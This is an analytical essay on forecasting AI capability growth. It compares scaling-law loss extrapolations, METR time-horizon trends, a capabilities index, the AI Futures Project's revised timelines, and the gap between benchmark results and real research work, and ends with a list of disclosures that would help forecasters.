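The following calculation is the author's own. It starts from GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's code and multiplies compute by 100 with no change in methods, data or tokenizer:

$$L = E + (0.761 - E)\times100^{-b}$$

If GPT-6.2 used about as much compute as the outside estimate for GPT-6, the new run would need $6\times10^{28}$ to $1.3\times10^{29}$ FLOP. That is within Epoch AI's range for 2030. If training compute grows fivefold each year, it would reach that level in a little under three years.

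| Floor $E$ | $b = 0.05$ | $b = 0.10$ | $b = 0.18$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

OpenAI expects new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. The public data are compatible with a run that lowers the loss to 0.61, well below that range, and with one that barely improves it, to 0.75. The compute needed to reach 0.70 varies much more. With a loss floor of 0.50, it takes 4.4 times as much compute if the scaling exponent is 0.18 and about 200 times as much if the exponent is 0.05. If the floor is 0.70, no amount of compute can bring the loss down to 0.70.

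The two extreme combinations of floor and exponent are probably the least likely, however, because among equally good fits a lower floor normally comes with a smaller exponent. The estimates from GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 follow this pattern. If GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's compute, the exponent is about 0.04 for a floor of 0.50 and 0.08 for a floor of 0.70, and the hundredfold run would finish at 0.72 or 0.74, both just short of OpenAI's window. If GPT-4.5 had only three times the compute, the lower floor would give 0.68, inside the window. An uncorrected change of tokenizer could alter any of these figures, but they suggest that compute alone is unlikely to produce the drop OpenAI expects.

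Training methods will improve too. If they improve by a factor of 2.5 a year over the three years it takes to increase compute a hundredfold, effective compute rises about 1,400-fold. With a floor of 0.50 and an exponent of 0.05, the final loss is then 0.68, compared with 0.71 from the increase in compute alone.

At OpenAI's recent pace, the loss would get there far sooner. By METR's fit, OpenAI's loss has fallen at a rate of 0.156 per year since February 2026, and its best internal model was at 0.732 in November. At that rate, the loss would reach 0.70 around February 2027 and 0.68 about two months later. This extrapolates from less than a year of data, and it would fail if the loss has a floor near 0.70. Results from the next few months could refute this forecast, which is not true of most cells in the table.

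Pachocki thinks the pace could increase. He thinks pretraining research could take off as suddenly as mathematics did, with many fundamental advances in quick succession conceivable as soon as 2027. He attributes only a smaller part of the 2026 fall to automation, but says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. The comparison with mathematics is imperfect, as he partly concedes, because pretraining research relies more on experiments, and an idea that takes a month to test on thousands of chips can't be confirmed as quickly as a proof.

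### Forecasting from task length

Many forecasters skip the loss and extend a trend in what models can do. The best-known trend is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on three sets of tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model they fitted an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of human time:

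$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $k$ is the steepness of the curve, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
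| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | about 4 hours |
| Best public models | November 2026 | up to 27 hours | – |

METR changed its tasks during this period, so small differences between the rows mean little, but the general direction is clear. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled every 196 days, or about seven months, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) confirmed with a revised set of tasks. A forecaster who extended that rate from the one-hour horizon of March 2025 would have predicted about seven hours for November 2026. The actual figure was nearly four times that. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the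 doubling time at 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

This trend has no term for compute, so extrapolating it assumes that compute, data, methods and reinforcement learning will together keep delivering the same gains. Pretraining compute can explain only a small part of the trend. If errors are proportional to reducible loss, the refit implies that fivefold annual growth in compute makes the tasks that models can complete a third longer each year, whereas METR measured tenfold growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay from early 2026, therefore predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute and could no longer grow so cheaply. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026.

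The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the estimate for any one model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* notes that only 14 samples bore on that model's result. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and one of its researchers told Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. METR has since added longer tasks. In November, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its longest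 tasks to its best programmers, a possible bias that remains untested.

### Forecasting from the capabilities index

The capabilities index gives a second trend, similar to the first. Frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, describes a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 3.7 months at 16.4 points a year and every 4.3 months at 14 points, very close to what METR found directly.

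The agreement should add little to anyone's confidence, because both measures draw on tasks with checkable answers, which reinforcement learning improves most. Epoch AI found that the acceleration in its data was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to other work. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that because benchmarks only rank models, questions such as whether progress has sped up or how large the returns to compute are have no definite answer on this scale. Task length is at least measured in a unit that people use outside AI.

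An index trend also reflects growth in spending. Naam cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. A forecaster who extends the trend to 2030 is therefore also predicting that spending will keep growing.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to model the causes as well. Its first scenario, AI 2027, appeared in April 2025. In that scenario, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, and superintelligence follows by early 2028, according to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

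By summer 2025, progress seemed to be behind the AI 2027 scenario. In August, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gave GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes, and a commenter pointed out that the scenario's steepest curve called for four hours by the end of the year. Another commenter noted that scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, were at 75%, while the scenario needed 85% by the end of that month. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, still well short of four hours.

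In December 2025 the group published a new model. The Japanese technology editor 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reports that its central dates were May 2031 for an AI that can do nearly all software development by itself and July 2034 for superintelligence. The earlier model had relied heavily on AI improving AI. The new one included power shortages, delays in building data centres and limits on chip supply, and is the only one of these three approaches that explicitly addresses compute.

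Four months later, Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of about four hours, which put progress only about four months behind the original curve. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that in November 2026, after METR's review of Anthropic, Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. Within twelve months, a careful group had made its central date about four years later and then reversed most of that change.

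Part of the reason is that the group relies on METR's data. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group's view that this is the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. When task length grows exponentially, small changes in the doubling time move a distant date by years. Going from a 27-hour horizon to a working month of 160 hours takes nine months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and a year and a half if it doubles every seven months. For a working year of 2,000 hours, the two rates give dates almost two years apart.

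### Benchmark tasks and real work

Naam's main complaint is that all of these graphs overstate what AI can do at work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often agents succeed at tasks their own researchers give them. After allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Estimates of this length based on the capabilities index are 41 and 33 times as long, and those in the original AI 2027 scenario are more than 100 times too long. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

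There are good reasons to expect a gap. METR's tasks are self-contained and have a definite test of success, whereas Lee points out that real assignments depend on other people, change during the work and may end in disagreement about whether the result is good. METR found signs of this in its update when it asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

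Defenders of the trend can answer that a constant gap only delays it. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace. Naam accepts this arithmetic, and also accepts that METR has always known its times were long because they describe a generally skilled programmer, while an expert on the particular codebase may be up to ten times faster. So the dispute is about whether AI performance on real work is improving at the same rate as on the benchmark.

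OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to the two figures for each month, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. That horizon doubled every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon barely grew, from 13 minutes to 16.

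Both sides are therefore describing something real, because agents at OpenAI are rapidly getting better at long tasks, which they sometimes fail, but remain unreliable at short ones. The 80% figures deserve less trust because they lie well outside the range of the data. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have given agents different work as the models improved. If that work is now harder, the true improvement is larger than it looks. The kind of task matters at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

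The benchmark trend seems to be a usable guide to the rate of change on well-defined tasks, but a forecaster would need to divide the level by ten or more for ordinary research work. The 80% figures are more relevant to a company that needs an agent it can leave unsupervised, and they give much less support for dramatic dates.

### Which disclosures would help most

Developers could narrow these ranges without publishing a training recipe. In order of how much each disclosure would help, they could publish:

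1. **Loss against compute.** OpenAI's graph with FLOP on the horizontal axis would help more than anything else. Even the compute of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 alone would go a long way. If the ratio turned out to be ten, the hundredfold example would shrink from a range of 0.61 to 0.75 to one of 0.72 to 0.74, for floors between 0.50 and 0.70. Better methods would still be mixed in with the compute, but a forecaster could at least see how much loss each generation of larger runs had removed.

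2. **The floor.** This would show how much room pretraining has left on OpenAI's code. Nobody can measure the floor directly, but OpenAI had to estimate one to forecast GPT-4's loss in 2023, and presumably still does. The estimate would be much more useful with its margin of error and a second one for general text.

3. **Runs of one fixed recipe at several scales.** Five or six models with the same data, tokenizer and methods, spread over a thousandfold range of compute, would isolate the exponent from everything else that changed between 2023 and 2026. A developer could use last year's recipe and give away very little. This comes third only because no real successor to GPT-6.2 will keep its recipe fixed, and because a fit to smaller runs still has to be stretched to the frontier.

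4. **The split between pretraining and reinforcement learning.** This would not change a forecast of loss at all. It would show whether reinforcement learning has caught up with pretraining, as Epoch AI expected in 2025, and so whether a developer can still buy a gain like o3's 22 points over GPT-4o without a larger base model. METR has already seen Anthropic's training compute for both, so the figures exist in a form that an outside reviewer can use.
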